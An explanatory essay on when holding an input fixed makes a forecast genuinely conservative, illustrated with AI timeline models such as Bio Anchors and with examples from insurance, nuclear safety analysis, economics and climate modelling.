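# When holding a variable fixed is not conservative in AI forecasting

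## What "conservative" means and how AI forecasts are built

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published Bio Anchors, a forecast of when artificial intelligence would become powerful enough to transform the world. One input was the speed at which AI methods improve, which Cotra set slightly slower than earlier studies had measured. The forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that this is about twenty years too late.

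Shading a rate is a mild form of a common habit among forecasters, who hold a quantity at its present level, extend a trend at its past slope, or leave out inventions that nobody has made yet. They often call these choices conservative, which implies that any error will be on the safe side. Whether it will be depends on which way the omitted change would have moved the forecast and on what people use the forecast for.

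### Four senses of the word

"Conservative" has at least four meanings in forecasting, and an assumption can be conservative in some of these senses but not others. The assumption that AI will progress slowly is one example.

| Sense | Meaning | Everyday example | Is "AI will progress slowly" conservative in this sense? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious in claim | Asserting less than the evidence might support | A witness who thinks the car was doing 70 testifies to "over 50" | Yes |
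| Protective | Erring towards more harm, so that precautions suffice | An engineer designs a footbridge for a crowd packed shoulder to shoulder | No, if the harm comes from AI arriving before anyone is ready |
| Status-quo | Staying close to the present state or the past trend | A household budgets for last winter's heating bill | Close to the present state, but not to the past trend, which has been fast |
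| A fortiori | Unfavourable to the author's own conclusion | A heat pump salesman does the sums with gas at its cheapest | Only if the author is arguing that AI will come soon |

A forecast that errs by putting transformative AI too late is safer for its author's credibility but more dangerous for anyone who has to prepare. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Bio Anchors, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls an estimate "aggressive" if it puts transformative AI sooner and "conservative" if it puts it later. He suspects that Bio Anchors leans late and admits that he prefers to err on the conservative side, and his own best guesses stay close to the report's dates. Yet he opens the essay by saying that the sooner such AI might come, the more important it is to think now about how to make the change go well.

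There is a good defence of what Karnofsky did, based on the a fortiori sense of "conservative". *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND Corporation manual for military planners, recommends the method for convincing a hostile audience. In the passages that Isegoria's *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but “obvious” things* (2017) reprints, the analyst accepts the rival weapon system's performance figures from its supporters and makes pessimistic assumptions about the system he prefers: "we bend over backwards to hurt our system". If his preferred system still wins, he has made his case. Karnofsky wanted to show that transformative AI is likely this century, and for that purpose he could fairly use an estimate that leans late, because it works against his conclusion.

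The manual adds that an analyst can use pessimistic values for only some parameters. For the few that decide the result, he must either use reasonable values or work out the break-even value at which the two systems perform equally and ask the audience whether it is believable. A handicap is also conservative only for the conclusion it works against. The same late date favors the conclusion that there are thirty years left to prepare, so it is not a conservative assumption for someone arguing that.

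Which assumption is protective depends on which harm one wants to avoid. A finance minister who worries mainly about spending billions on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary would consider it dangerous to assume fast progress.

### Death rates that stay fixed

Insurers have long dealt with this problem. A life insurer pays when a customer dies, while a pension fund pays until the customer dies. If both assume that death rates will stay constant and people then live longer, the assumption protects the insurer, which collects premiums for more years and pays out later, but leaves the fund owing pensions for years it had not budgeted for. If the fund expected to pay someone 10,000 a year for 18 years and the person lives three years longer than that, the total rises from 180,000 to 210,000, or about 17 percent, ignoring interest. In ThinkAdvisor's *How Long Will You Live* (2013), a Society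 of Actuaries spokesman describes improving mortality as good news for life insurance and "bad news" for annuities, which pay an income for life.

No single death rate is conservative for every insurance policy, so European law has two tests. The *Mortality risk sub-module*, in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, requires insurers to hold capital against a sudden, permanent rise of 15 percent in death rates, but only on policies where more deaths mean larger liabilities. The *Longevity risk sub-module* requires capital against a permanent fall of 20 percent, but only on policies where fewer deaths mean larger liabilities.

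Pension forecasters have tended to underestimate how long people will live. Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012), in the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report*, cite a finding that 20-year forecasts of life expectancy in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States were too low by three years on average. The forecasters had not frozen death rates, but they seem to have assumed that improvement would slow down, and it didn't. If people again outlive the forecasts, the liabilities of US corporate pension plans could rise by some 9 percent. Many regulations require pension providers to use the latest death rates but not to allow for future improvement. The resulting forecasts look careful because the data are recent, but they err by underestimating lifespans, which leaves funds short of money.

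The same report describes a case in which both directions of risk applied to a single contract. In the 1980s, investors began to buy life insurance policies from people who were dying of AIDS. The patient got cash immediately, and the investor took over the premiums and collected the payout when the patient died. Effective HIV drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, and patients who had expected to live for months lived for years. The investors had to keep paying premiums and wait longer for the payout, and Oppers and colleagues crudely estimate their losses at 20 percent or more. The insurers received more premiums and paid out later.

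All this assumes that death rates fall. *What if mortality stops improving?* (2023), from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, suggests that the past decade in the United States casts doubt on the usual assumption of continued improvement. If death rates rose, holding them fixed in a forecast would hurt the life insurer and protect the pension fund. Whether holding a variable fixed is conservative therefore depends on which way it is likely to move and who loses if it does.

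### The Golden Rule of Forecasting

Staying near the status quo nonetheless has defenders with experimental evidence. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) reduce good practice to the advice "be conservative" and spell it out in a checklist of 28 guidelines. Of the 105 papers they found with experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. On average, following a guideline cut forecast error by 31 percent.

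Several of the results favour predicting less change than recent data suggest. "Damping" a trend, which means shrinking it towards no change, reduced error by 12 percent on average across eight papers. In series where the recent trend ran against the causes that experts believed to be at work, dropping the trend altogether reduced error by 31 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues define a conservative forecast as one that is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They started with the rule "expect little change" but gave it up because it led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment, shrinking its growth forecast toward the status quo would ignore what economists know about such reforms. A conservative forecast often predicts little change, but a company that cuts the price of its baked beans by 20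 percent should not forecast unchanged sales.

One of their examples, Moore's Law, is closely related to AI. They describe it as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, a pattern that had held for more than half a century. They conclude that a forecaster who assumes a slowdown without strong evidence that the causes have changed is *not* being conservative. By this standard, forecasters need evidence to adjust a long, steady trend downwards just as much as upwards.

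Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the word "conservative" might lead to misunderstandings. In their reply, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) concede that their usage differs somewhat from the Oxford English Dictionary's. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the Golden Rule's main ideas but think they fit the "average" situation, and advise against applying the rule automatically.

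AI differs considerably from the average forecasting situation. Much of the evidence on trends comes from sales and economic series, over horizons of months to a few years. One guideline covers forecasts that reach further ahead than the data reach back, which is common in AI, but its measured benefit comes from a single paper on first-year sales of new drugs. Goodwin also wanted more work on how far the principles apply to probabilities and ranges, the form that most AI forecasts take, and Green and colleagues agreed. People can also disagree widely about what "cumulative knowledge" implies. Armstrong and colleagues cite the warming projections of the UN's climate panel as a breach of good forecasting, based on an audit by two of those three researchers, while most climate scientists think the accumulated physics implies those projections.

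Green and colleagues, who wrote the Golden Rule, argue that protective assumptions are not the forecaster's business and that the precautionary principle confuses forecasting with decision-making. The forecaster should supply unbiased estimates of what may happen and how likely it is, and the decision-maker should then weigh costs and benefits. This division of labour can be useful even to someone who doubts their wider case against precaution. European insurers work in roughly that order, calculating their liabilities with the death rates they expect and only then applying the shock. If a forecaster builds the safety margin into the forecast itself, the next user can't see it or tell which way it shifts the forecast.

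### The parts of an AI forecast

Developers make a modern AI system by *training* a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside. The network guesses at many examples, and after each round a procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the next guesses. This takes a great deal of computation, which people in the field call *compute* and count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Figures this large are easier to discuss in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

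Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same result with less compute, and this is *algorithmic progress*. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a successor to Bio Anchors, combines the two into *effective compute*: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If one FLOP with the methods of 2025 does the work of ten with the methods of 2020, a developer with the same machines has ten times the effective compute. Physical compute is in turn the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, times the dollars spent, so for the largest training run

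effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when one measures them in OOMs per year.

That gives the speed. The distance comes from the *training requirement*, the effective compute that a forecaster assumes is needed to train an AI with a given ability. Nobody knows this number. Bio Anchors used several guesses, most of them based on comparisons with the human brain. The ability in question is often *AGI*, AI that can do practically all cognitive work as well as a human professional. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach that ability, which in this kind of model happens when the largest training run meets the requirement. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance in Bio Anchors at about twelve OOMs. Covering it would take 24 years at half an OOM a year (a round figure, for illustration) and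 12 years at one OOM a year.

*Takeoff* is the late period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it. Davidson measures it from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and calls that starting point fairly arbitrary. The distance to cover is the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do only the 20 percent. Dividing the gap by the average speed of crossing it gives the approximate length of takeoff.

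Three simplifications are common in such models, and each one freezes a different part of the calculation.

Holding compute fixed removes two of the three factors. If 0.3 of the half OOM a year comes from more and cheaper machines and 0.2 from better methods, the twelve OOMs would take 60 years with compute fixed instead of 24. Even that assumes researchers keep finding better methods at the same pace with no new hardware to test them on.

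Assuming smooth trends means that all three factors keep growing at their past rates. Holding compute fixed also assumes the status quo continues, but it fixes the level of compute rather than its growth rate. The two assumptions can give dates decades apart.

The assumption that no new paradigm will appear affects the estimate of how much compute AGI requires. In Davidson's framework, AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches. Enough compute would have produced it even with the ideas of 2020, and better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. A new kind of AI that learned far more efficiently would make AGI arrive earlier than the model predicts. But if current approaches can't produce AGI at any scale, as some of the critics Karnofsky answers believe, then the model's date is too early.

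## When fixing an input gives a true bound

When a forecaster fixes an input, the error can fall only on the intended side, which makes the result a true *bound*, if four conditions hold:

1. The output moves in one known direction with the fixed input, and the chosen value lies at the correct end.
2. The other inputs do not respond to the fixed one.
3. The output that the forecaster computes is the one that the decision depends on.
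4. If the input is uncertain, the chosen value covers its range.

Suppose AGI needs 8 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Physical compute growth adds 0.6 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress adds 0.4, so AGI is 8 years away. These rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at 0.7 OOMs a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of algorithmic progress equivalent to 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs a year.

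### One direction, and the right end

If faster compute growth always brings AGI sooner, and growth never falls below 0.3 OOMs a year, then plugging in 0.3 gives the latest possible date, a little over 11 years away. Plugging in 0.6 because it is slightly below the recent trend doesn't give a bound if a shortage of chips or electricity could push growth lower.

People can also be wrong about which direction is conservative. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear operators from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, describes a tank for radioactive liquor that heats itself. The designers provided enough cooling for the hottest liquor and apparently gave little thought to overcooling. In operation the tank got too cold, so the operators shut down two of its four cooling coils. Reviewers later realised that liquor could leak into an idle coil and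 flow out past the shielding when someone reopened it. Nobody recorded an unusual dose, but the extra cooling had created a new hazard.

Two cautious choices can work against each other even when the direction of each one's effect is clear. In *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, warns that conservative assumptions sometimes cancel out, and that an assumption can stop being conservative partway through an accident. Suppose an AI forecaster halves compute growth to 0.3 to avoid exaggerating, then assumes that AGI needs only 5 more OOMs to avoid preparing too late. The forecast is now about 7 years, earlier than the original 8, but someone who knew only about the halved growth rate would expect it to err late.

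### Inputs that respond

So far one input has moved while the others stayed put. Suppose instead that the output f depends on x and y, and that y itself changes when x does. Then

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) × (dy/dx).

The total effect of x is its direct effect, with y held fixed, plus its effect through y. Holding y fixed drops the second term, which causes no error if y doesn't respond to x, because dy/dx is then zero.

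*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. Raising x by one unit directly raises the outcome by 0.35. It also raises a second variable by 0.2, and each unit of that variable adds 0.65 to the outcome, so this adds another 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but an analyst who holds the second variable fixed will find only 0.35.

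If we hold compute fixed in the AI example while algorithms still add 0.4 OOMs a year, AGI is 20 years away. Two people with opposite purposes might call that figure conservative. One wants to show that AGI is coming and argues that it would be at most 20 years off even if compute never grew again. The other wants governments to cap compute and argues that a cap would keep AGI at least 20 years away.

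Both have assumed that algorithmic progress is unaffected by the freeze. Without new hardware for experiments, progress might slow down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes such a link. If the rate halves to 0.2, AGI is 40 years away and the first person is wrong. But companies that can't buy more machines might put their money and best people into algorithms. If the rate doubles to 0.8, AGI is 10 years away and the second person is wrong.

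| If compute freezes and algorithmic progress... | Direct effect of the freeze | Effect through algorithms | Total delay | Years to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stays at 0.4 | +12 years | 0 | 12 years | 20 |
| halves to 0.2 | +12 years | +20 years | 32 years | 40 |
| doubles to 0.8 | +12 years | −10 years | 2 years | 10 |

So 20 years is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time to AGI. It can still serve as a latest date for someone who expects compute to keep growing. Suppose algorithmic progress falls linearly from 0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year as compute growth falls from 0.6 to zero. Then AGI arrives within 20 years if compute grows by at least 0.15 OOMs a year, and takes longer if compute grows more slowly.

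The direct effect isn't constant either. Statisticians call it the *controlled direct effect*, and *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that it may depend on the value at which the analyst holds the other variable. In the AI example, a freeze delays AGI by 12 years if algorithms supply 0.4 OOMs a year throughout, and by 30 years, from 10 years away to 40, if they supply 0.2.

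However, a forecaster only needs to know the direction of the response, not its size, to get a true bound. If algorithmic progress can only slow down when compute stops growing, 20 years is the earliest date, and the advocate of a cap is right. If progress can only speed up, 20 years is the latest date.

In economics, the Le Chatelier principle gives conditions under which holding an input fixed yields a true bound. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) extends it to a wide range of cases. Suppose flour gets cheaper and a baker bakes more bread. She has only one oven at first, but in the long run she can buy a second. Because ovens and flour each make the other more useful, she then uses even more flour. An economist who holds the number of ovens fixed therefore gets a true lower bound on the long-run increase in her flour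 use. The theorem requires the choices to be complements in this way, so it would give no such guarantee for an AI company that may treat algorithms as a substitute for compute.

Leaving out a response can change whether a model predicts that progress will speed up or slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how the pace of algorithmic discovery changes when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. It adds together a direct effect, since past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find, and an effect through AI, since better algorithms make more capable AI, which helps with the research. With no growth in compute or human labour, progress speeds up if the pace of discovery rises by more than 1 percent in total and slows down if it rises by less. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6 percent and the effect through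 AI is 0.5 percent (invented figures). Someone who held AI's contribution fixed would count only the 0.6 percent and forecast a slowdown, but the total is 1.1 percent, so progress speeds up.

### The output that the decision depends on

A number can be a valid bound on a quantity other than the one that matters. This can happen with reactors as well as insurance policies, and the IAEA wants analysts to choose conservative values separately for each type of accident and each safety criterion.

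The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum notes that if analysts exaggerate the danger of an accident, the resulting rules may require more inspection and maintenance, and the workers who do it may absorb significant radiation over the years. The analysis was conservative about accidents, but the overall risk, which the operator has a duty to keep low, may have gone up. Exaggerating the accident risk can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place for longer.

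In the AI example, the output is the date of AGI. Assuming that AGI needs 6 OOMs instead of 8 is protective for someone preparing for AGI. But an employment minister may care more about when AI can do half of all office work, which might take only 2 more OOMs. The assumption doesn't help the minister, who would then have two years to prepare.

### Covering the range

Often nobody knows the true value of an input, so the chosen value has to be extreme enough to cover any value the input could take. An average is not extreme enough. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, with a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (a gigabecquerel is a billion atomic decays per second). A limit of 3.4 gigabecquerels would have covered 99 percent of them, but the most active consignment measured 29, and a future one could be higher.

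Setting an input slightly below the top of its range may not matter much, unless something new happens at the top. The Forum's example is a liquid that might be radioactive enough to heat itself. An analyst who used a lower value for its radioactivity would miss a whole class of accidents as well as underestimate the familiar ones.

Covering every input's full range widens the bounds quickly, because the margins multiply. If an analyst makes three inputs ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose comes out 1,000 times too high. Similarly, in AI forecasting, if AGI might need anywhere from 5 to 12 OOMs, and effective compute might grow by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs a year, the bounds are about 3 years and 24 years. Those are true bounds if the ranges are right, but they are too far apart for most planning.

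The IAEA lets analysts narrow the bounds by ignoring combinations of conditions that can't physically occur together, as long as they include the worst combination that can. To do the same, an AI forecaster would still have to know how inputs such as compute and algorithms depend on each other.

### Level, rate, ratio and rule

A forecaster can fix the level of compute, its growth rate, its ratio to another quantity, or the rule people use to decide how much to buy. In all four versions of the example below, algorithms contribute 0.4 OOMs a year.

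| What stays fixed | Assumption about compute | Years to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Developers never have more than today | 20 |
| Growth rate | It grows by 0.6 OOMs a year | 8 |
| Ratio | Spending stays at the same share of a world economy growing 3 percent a year, while chips improve by 0.17 OOMs per dollar a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports | About 14 |
| Rule | It grows by 0.6 OOMs a year while revenue covers the cost, and after that spending keeps to a fixed share of the economy | 8 if revenue always keeps up, about 11 if it stops doing so after four years |

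Each version could pass for a status-quo assumption, but each makes something else change. If compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and chips supply only 0.17 OOMs of that, spending has to rise about 2.7-fold every year, reaching more than 2,700 times its present level after eight years. A forecaster who holds the compute trend constant is therefore assuming an enormous increase in what companies spend.

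Fixing a ratio can produce drastic results. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow examined the Harrod-Domar model, in which production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, like one tractor per driver. In that model, if the savings rate departs even slightly from its balanced value, the economy falls into growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow traced this conclusion to the fixed proportions. Once he let firms substitute capital for labour, the economy could adjust and reach steady growth. In AI, if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to make any progress, moving more people into algorithms during a freeze achieves nothing, and the 10-year scenario is impossible.

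To forecast inflation, a central bank must assume either a level for the interest rate it will itself set or a rule for how that rate changes. Goodhart (2005), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, recounts that the Bank of England mainly assumed an unchanged rate until 2004, although people often expected it to change. The assumption caused no practical trouble in two-year forecasts, but it led to nonsensical trends in longer simulations, so the Bank's staff had to add a rule that makes the interest rate react to the economy.

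The Bank then switched to the path of interest rates implied by financial markets. Goodhart found that beyond a year ahead, those implied rates had predicted actual rates less well than assuming no change. He also liked that the constant-rate assumption pushed the rate-setting committee to act promptly. Its members disliked publishing a forecast that missed the inflation target, and with the future rate held constant, they could correct the forecast only by changing the rate at once. So holding an input fixed can be useful, and can even predict better than the alternative, without giving a bound.

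### Every model holds something fixed

No model can let everything vary. Solow begins his paper by granting that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He thinks the skill lies in choosing simplifications that don't affect the results much. He calls an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and he wants crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic. Which assumptions are crucial depends on the question. Ricardo could treat transport costs as a minor complication in his theory of trade, but they were vital to von Thünen, who studied the layout of farming around a town.

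This reply is right, but it doesn't justify calling the assumption "conservative". It is reasonable to hold compute fixed to see what follows. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their first models and explain that they want to isolate the feedback that runs through algorithms. They then relax the assumption and let the income from AI pay for more compute, so a reader can see what the first models left out and how including it changes the results.

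Sometimes an analyst is right to call a fixed input conservative. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends treating every sealed radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest one, provided this doesn't force needless precautions on the weak ones. It also accepts a safety case in which some elements are optimistic, as long as the overall result is conservative, and it wants authors to identify both their optimistic and their conservative assumptions.

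By that standard, a forecaster can publish the 20-year figure as a forecast of when AGI would arrive if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at today's pace. To call the figure conservative, the forecaster would need evidence about how fast algorithms improve once compute stops growing.

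## Climate models: the result depends on which quantity is held fixed

Climate scientists have needed evidence of this kind since at least the 1960s, because many parts of the climate affect one another. When they held a quantity fixed, the forecast was sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

### Two kinds of humidity

Water vapour is the most important greenhouse gas, and warm air can hold more of it than cold air. This creates the water-vapour feedback, in which warming from carbon dioxide (CO2) keeps more vapour in the air, and the extra vapour traps more heat and warms the air further.

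In *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the effect of doubling CO2 on a single column of air that represented the whole atmosphere. The surface warmed by 1.3 °C when they fixed absolute humidity (the amount of water vapour in the air) and by 2.4 °C when they fixed relative humidity (that amount as a share of the most the air can hold at its temperature). Mitchell (2015) recounts both results in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

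Held and Soden (2000), in *Water Vapor Feedback and Global Warming*, give a short formula for the difference:

warming = direct warming / (1 − β).

The direct warming from doubled CO2, with everything else fixed, is about 1 °C. Each degree of warming also increases water vapour, which causes a further β degrees of warming, and β is estimated at about 0.4. So the first degree brings another 0.4, which brings another 0.16, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 °C. Holding absolute humidity fixed sets β to zero.

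Manabe and Wetherald's two versions each hold a different measure of humidity at today's value. Either could pass for a status-quo assumption, but both measures can't stay fixed as the world warms. Held and Soden point out that if the amount of vapour stays fixed, relative humidity has to fall by 6 percent for every degree of warming in the warmest parts of the lower atmosphere, and by 15 percent in the coldest. A modeller who assumed "no change" in vapour would therefore be forecasting a large change in relative humidity.

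There are good reasons to prefer fixed relative humidity. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) note in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* that if the climate cooled and the vapour stayed fixed, some air would contain more vapour than it can hold. It would be odd to use an assumption for warming that is physically impossible for cooling. Manabe and Wetherald also had measurements showing that relative humidity differs only modestly between summer and winter. Later observations and several generations of climate models have supported their choice of fixed relative humidity.

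The size of the error also depends on which other feedbacks the modeller leaves out. Suppose that melting snow and ice, which exposes darker ground, adds another 0.2 to β (an illustrative figure). Without the vapour feedback, 1 °C of direct warming becomes 1.25 °C. With it, the total is 2.5 °C, twice as much. If the other feedbacks added 0.4, the vapour feedback would triple the warming. Held and Soden consider a factor of three or more possible once the feedbacks interact.

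Holding the amount of water vapour fixed made the calculated warming too small, but four years before Manabe and Wetherald, the German meteorologist Fritz Möller got far too much warming by holding other quantities fixed. He fixed relative humidity, as they later did, but calculated the temperature from the heat budget at the surface and in effect held evaporation and the direct flow of heat into the air constant. In reality, both rise steeply when the surface gets warmer than the air above it. Möller's calculation gave an implausibly large warming, and according to Mitchell, he concluded that the whole theory that CO2 changes the climate was "very questionable".

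Manabe and Wetherald also held other quantities fixed, including clouds and the reflectivity of the ground. Their result for cloudless skies was close to today's central estimate of 3 °C. Jeevanjee and colleagues explain that the agreement was partly luck, because errors in the radiation calculation offset the missing feedbacks.

### Committed warming

The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate research assessment body, projected warming of about 0.1 °C per decade for two decades even if greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the planet) had stayed at their 2000 concentrations. That is half the rate it expected if emissions continued. In one chart the IPCC labelled the warming at constant concentrations "the committed warming", and many people thought past emissions had already made it unavoidable.

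Holding the CO2 concentration fixed was not a conservative assumption, because the concentration doesn't stay constant by itself. Land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit each year, so it stays constant only if people keep emitting. Hausfather (2021), in *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, puts the necessary emissions at around 30 percent of the current level, falling over time. Most of the "committed" warming came from these future emissions. Modellers fixed concentrations because, until the mid-2000s, many of their models had no carbon cycle and couldn't calculate how the concentration would change if emissions stopped.

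If people stop emitting CO2, the oceans keep warming in response to past heating. As they warm, they take less heat out of the air, which raises surface temperatures. Meanwhile, land and sea keep absorbing CO2, which lowers temperatures. By coincidence, the two effects roughly cancel.

MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, tested this with 18 models. In each model, people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough to warm the world by about 2 °C, and then stopped at once. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29 °C, with an average of −0.07 °C.

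The table compares three futures, each with one quantity held constant. The first row combines the best estimate in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with current emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year. The other rows use Hausfather's figures.

| What stays fixed | CO2 that people go on emitting | Further warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
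| CO2 emissions at today's rate | All of today's | About 0.18 °C per decade from CO2 alone |
| Concentrations at today's level | About 30 percent of today's, then less | 0.4 to 0.5 °C over a few centuries |
| CO2 emissions at zero | None | About zero, give or take 0.3 °C |

Even the last row does not change emissions of other pollutants. Hausfather reports that if people also stopped emitting aerosols, the world would end up about 0.4 °C warmer than if they stopped emitting only CO2. If they stopped emitting all greenhouse gases but kept emitting aerosols, it would be about 0.5 °C cooler by 2100, mainly because methane breaks down within a couple of decades. If they stopped emitting both, temperatures would rise for some 20 years and then fall, ending about 0.2 °C lower.

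Assuming fixed concentrations might protect a town that is sizing its storm drains, because it adds some warming that may never come. But the same assumption makes emissions cuts look less useful to a government deciding whether to make them, because it counts avoidable warming as unavoidable. Zero further warming after emissions stop is also only a best estimate. According to *Global warming after net zero*, a review in *Frontiers in Science*, the warming after that point could exceed 15 percent of the total, so a planner who needs an upper bound can't use zero.

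### Sea level in the 2007 report

The same 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Ice sheets raise the sea when they melt and when glaciers carry ice into the ocean faster than snow replaces it. In 2001 the IPCC had thought it very unlikely that faster ice flow would speed up sea-level rise during this century. By 2007 glaciers in Greenland and parts of Antarctica had accelerated. IPCC authors acknowledged that the question was open again, but they had no models of the key processes.

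The IPCC therefore took the contribution from recent acceleration, measured between 1993 and 2003, and assumed that it would "persist unchanged". It also tried two alternatives. If the acceleration was a temporary adjustment that would fade over a century or so, the sea would rise 2 centimetres less. If ice flow instead increased in proportion to warming, the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 centimetres. So any underestimate from holding the flow constant was likely to be much larger than any overestimate. The IPCC added that it couldn't rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

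Many readers still took 59 centimetres as an upper bound, or close to one. The previous report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so they could easily conclude that the danger had shrunk. Earthdive's *Sea level rise by 2100 'below 2m'*, a copy of a 2008 BBC News story, says the IPCC thought a rise of 28 to 43 centimetres probable and 59 possible. The figures 28 and 43 are the midpoints of the IPCC's lowest and highest scenarios, so they leave out most of the uncertainty within each scenario. But the story also explains that the IPCC had excluded the mechanism that could add the most water quickly.

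In its 2013 report, the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow, and its likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 ran from 28 centimetres with low emissions to 98 with very high ones. It attributed the increase over its previous projections mainly to better modelling of ice on land. It also warned that if parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the seabed began to collapse, they could add several tenths of a metre. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC gave likely ranges of 28 to 55 centimetres for very low emissions and 63 to 101 for very high ones. It warned separately that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out".

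The 2007 report was cautious in what it claimed, since it gave no estimate for a process that nobody could model. It disclosed the omission, but leaving the process out was still the less safe choice for someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

### Baselines that were too high

Other fixed assumptions in climate work exaggerated the problem or the cost of solving it. The best known is RCP8.5, one of several emission pathways that modellers drew up around 2010. It assumes little or no climate policy for the rest of the century and about a fivefold increase in coal use. Its developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021).

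Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters objected to that label in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. Coal use was no longer growing as the pathway required, and governments had adopted some policies, so a forecast that held climate policy at zero no longer described business as usual. The IPCC expects 3.3 to 5.7 °C of warming by the end of the century with very high emissions. Scenarios in which governments continue their current policies reach 2.2 to 3.5 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming*.

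Schwalm and colleagues replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions to date within 1 percent and was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They therefore think it remains useful for studying physical risks in the next few decades. That seems a fair defence for that purpose, but it doesn't justify treating the scenario's values for 2100 as a forecast. The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use the correction, and complained in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that a newspaper op-ed had drawn on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument to dismiss the need for rapid cuts.

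So a no-policy baseline is protective when an engineer uses it to test whether a bridge would survive. But when a campaigner uses it to show how much damage a climate law would prevent, it favours the campaigner's conclusion, and an a fortiori argument would need a lower baseline.

### The price of solar power

Energy models also had trouble with solar panels, whose cost has historically fallen by about a fifth each time total production doubled. Cheaper panels sell better, and the extra production makes them cheaper still. Many modellers worried about extrapolating this indefinitely, so they gave solar a *floor cost*, below which its price could never fall. If a panel costs 100 today and the floor is 50, the cost stops falling after about three doublings of production. Without the floor, six doublings would take it to 26. The floor cuts a feedback loop, much as holding absolute humidity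 fixed does.

Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected more than 2,900 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year. No projection exceeded 6 percent, according to CleanTechnica's *The Cost Of Solar Has Fallen More Quickly Than Experts Predicted* (2022). Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which amounts to a drop of 80 percent over a decade, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

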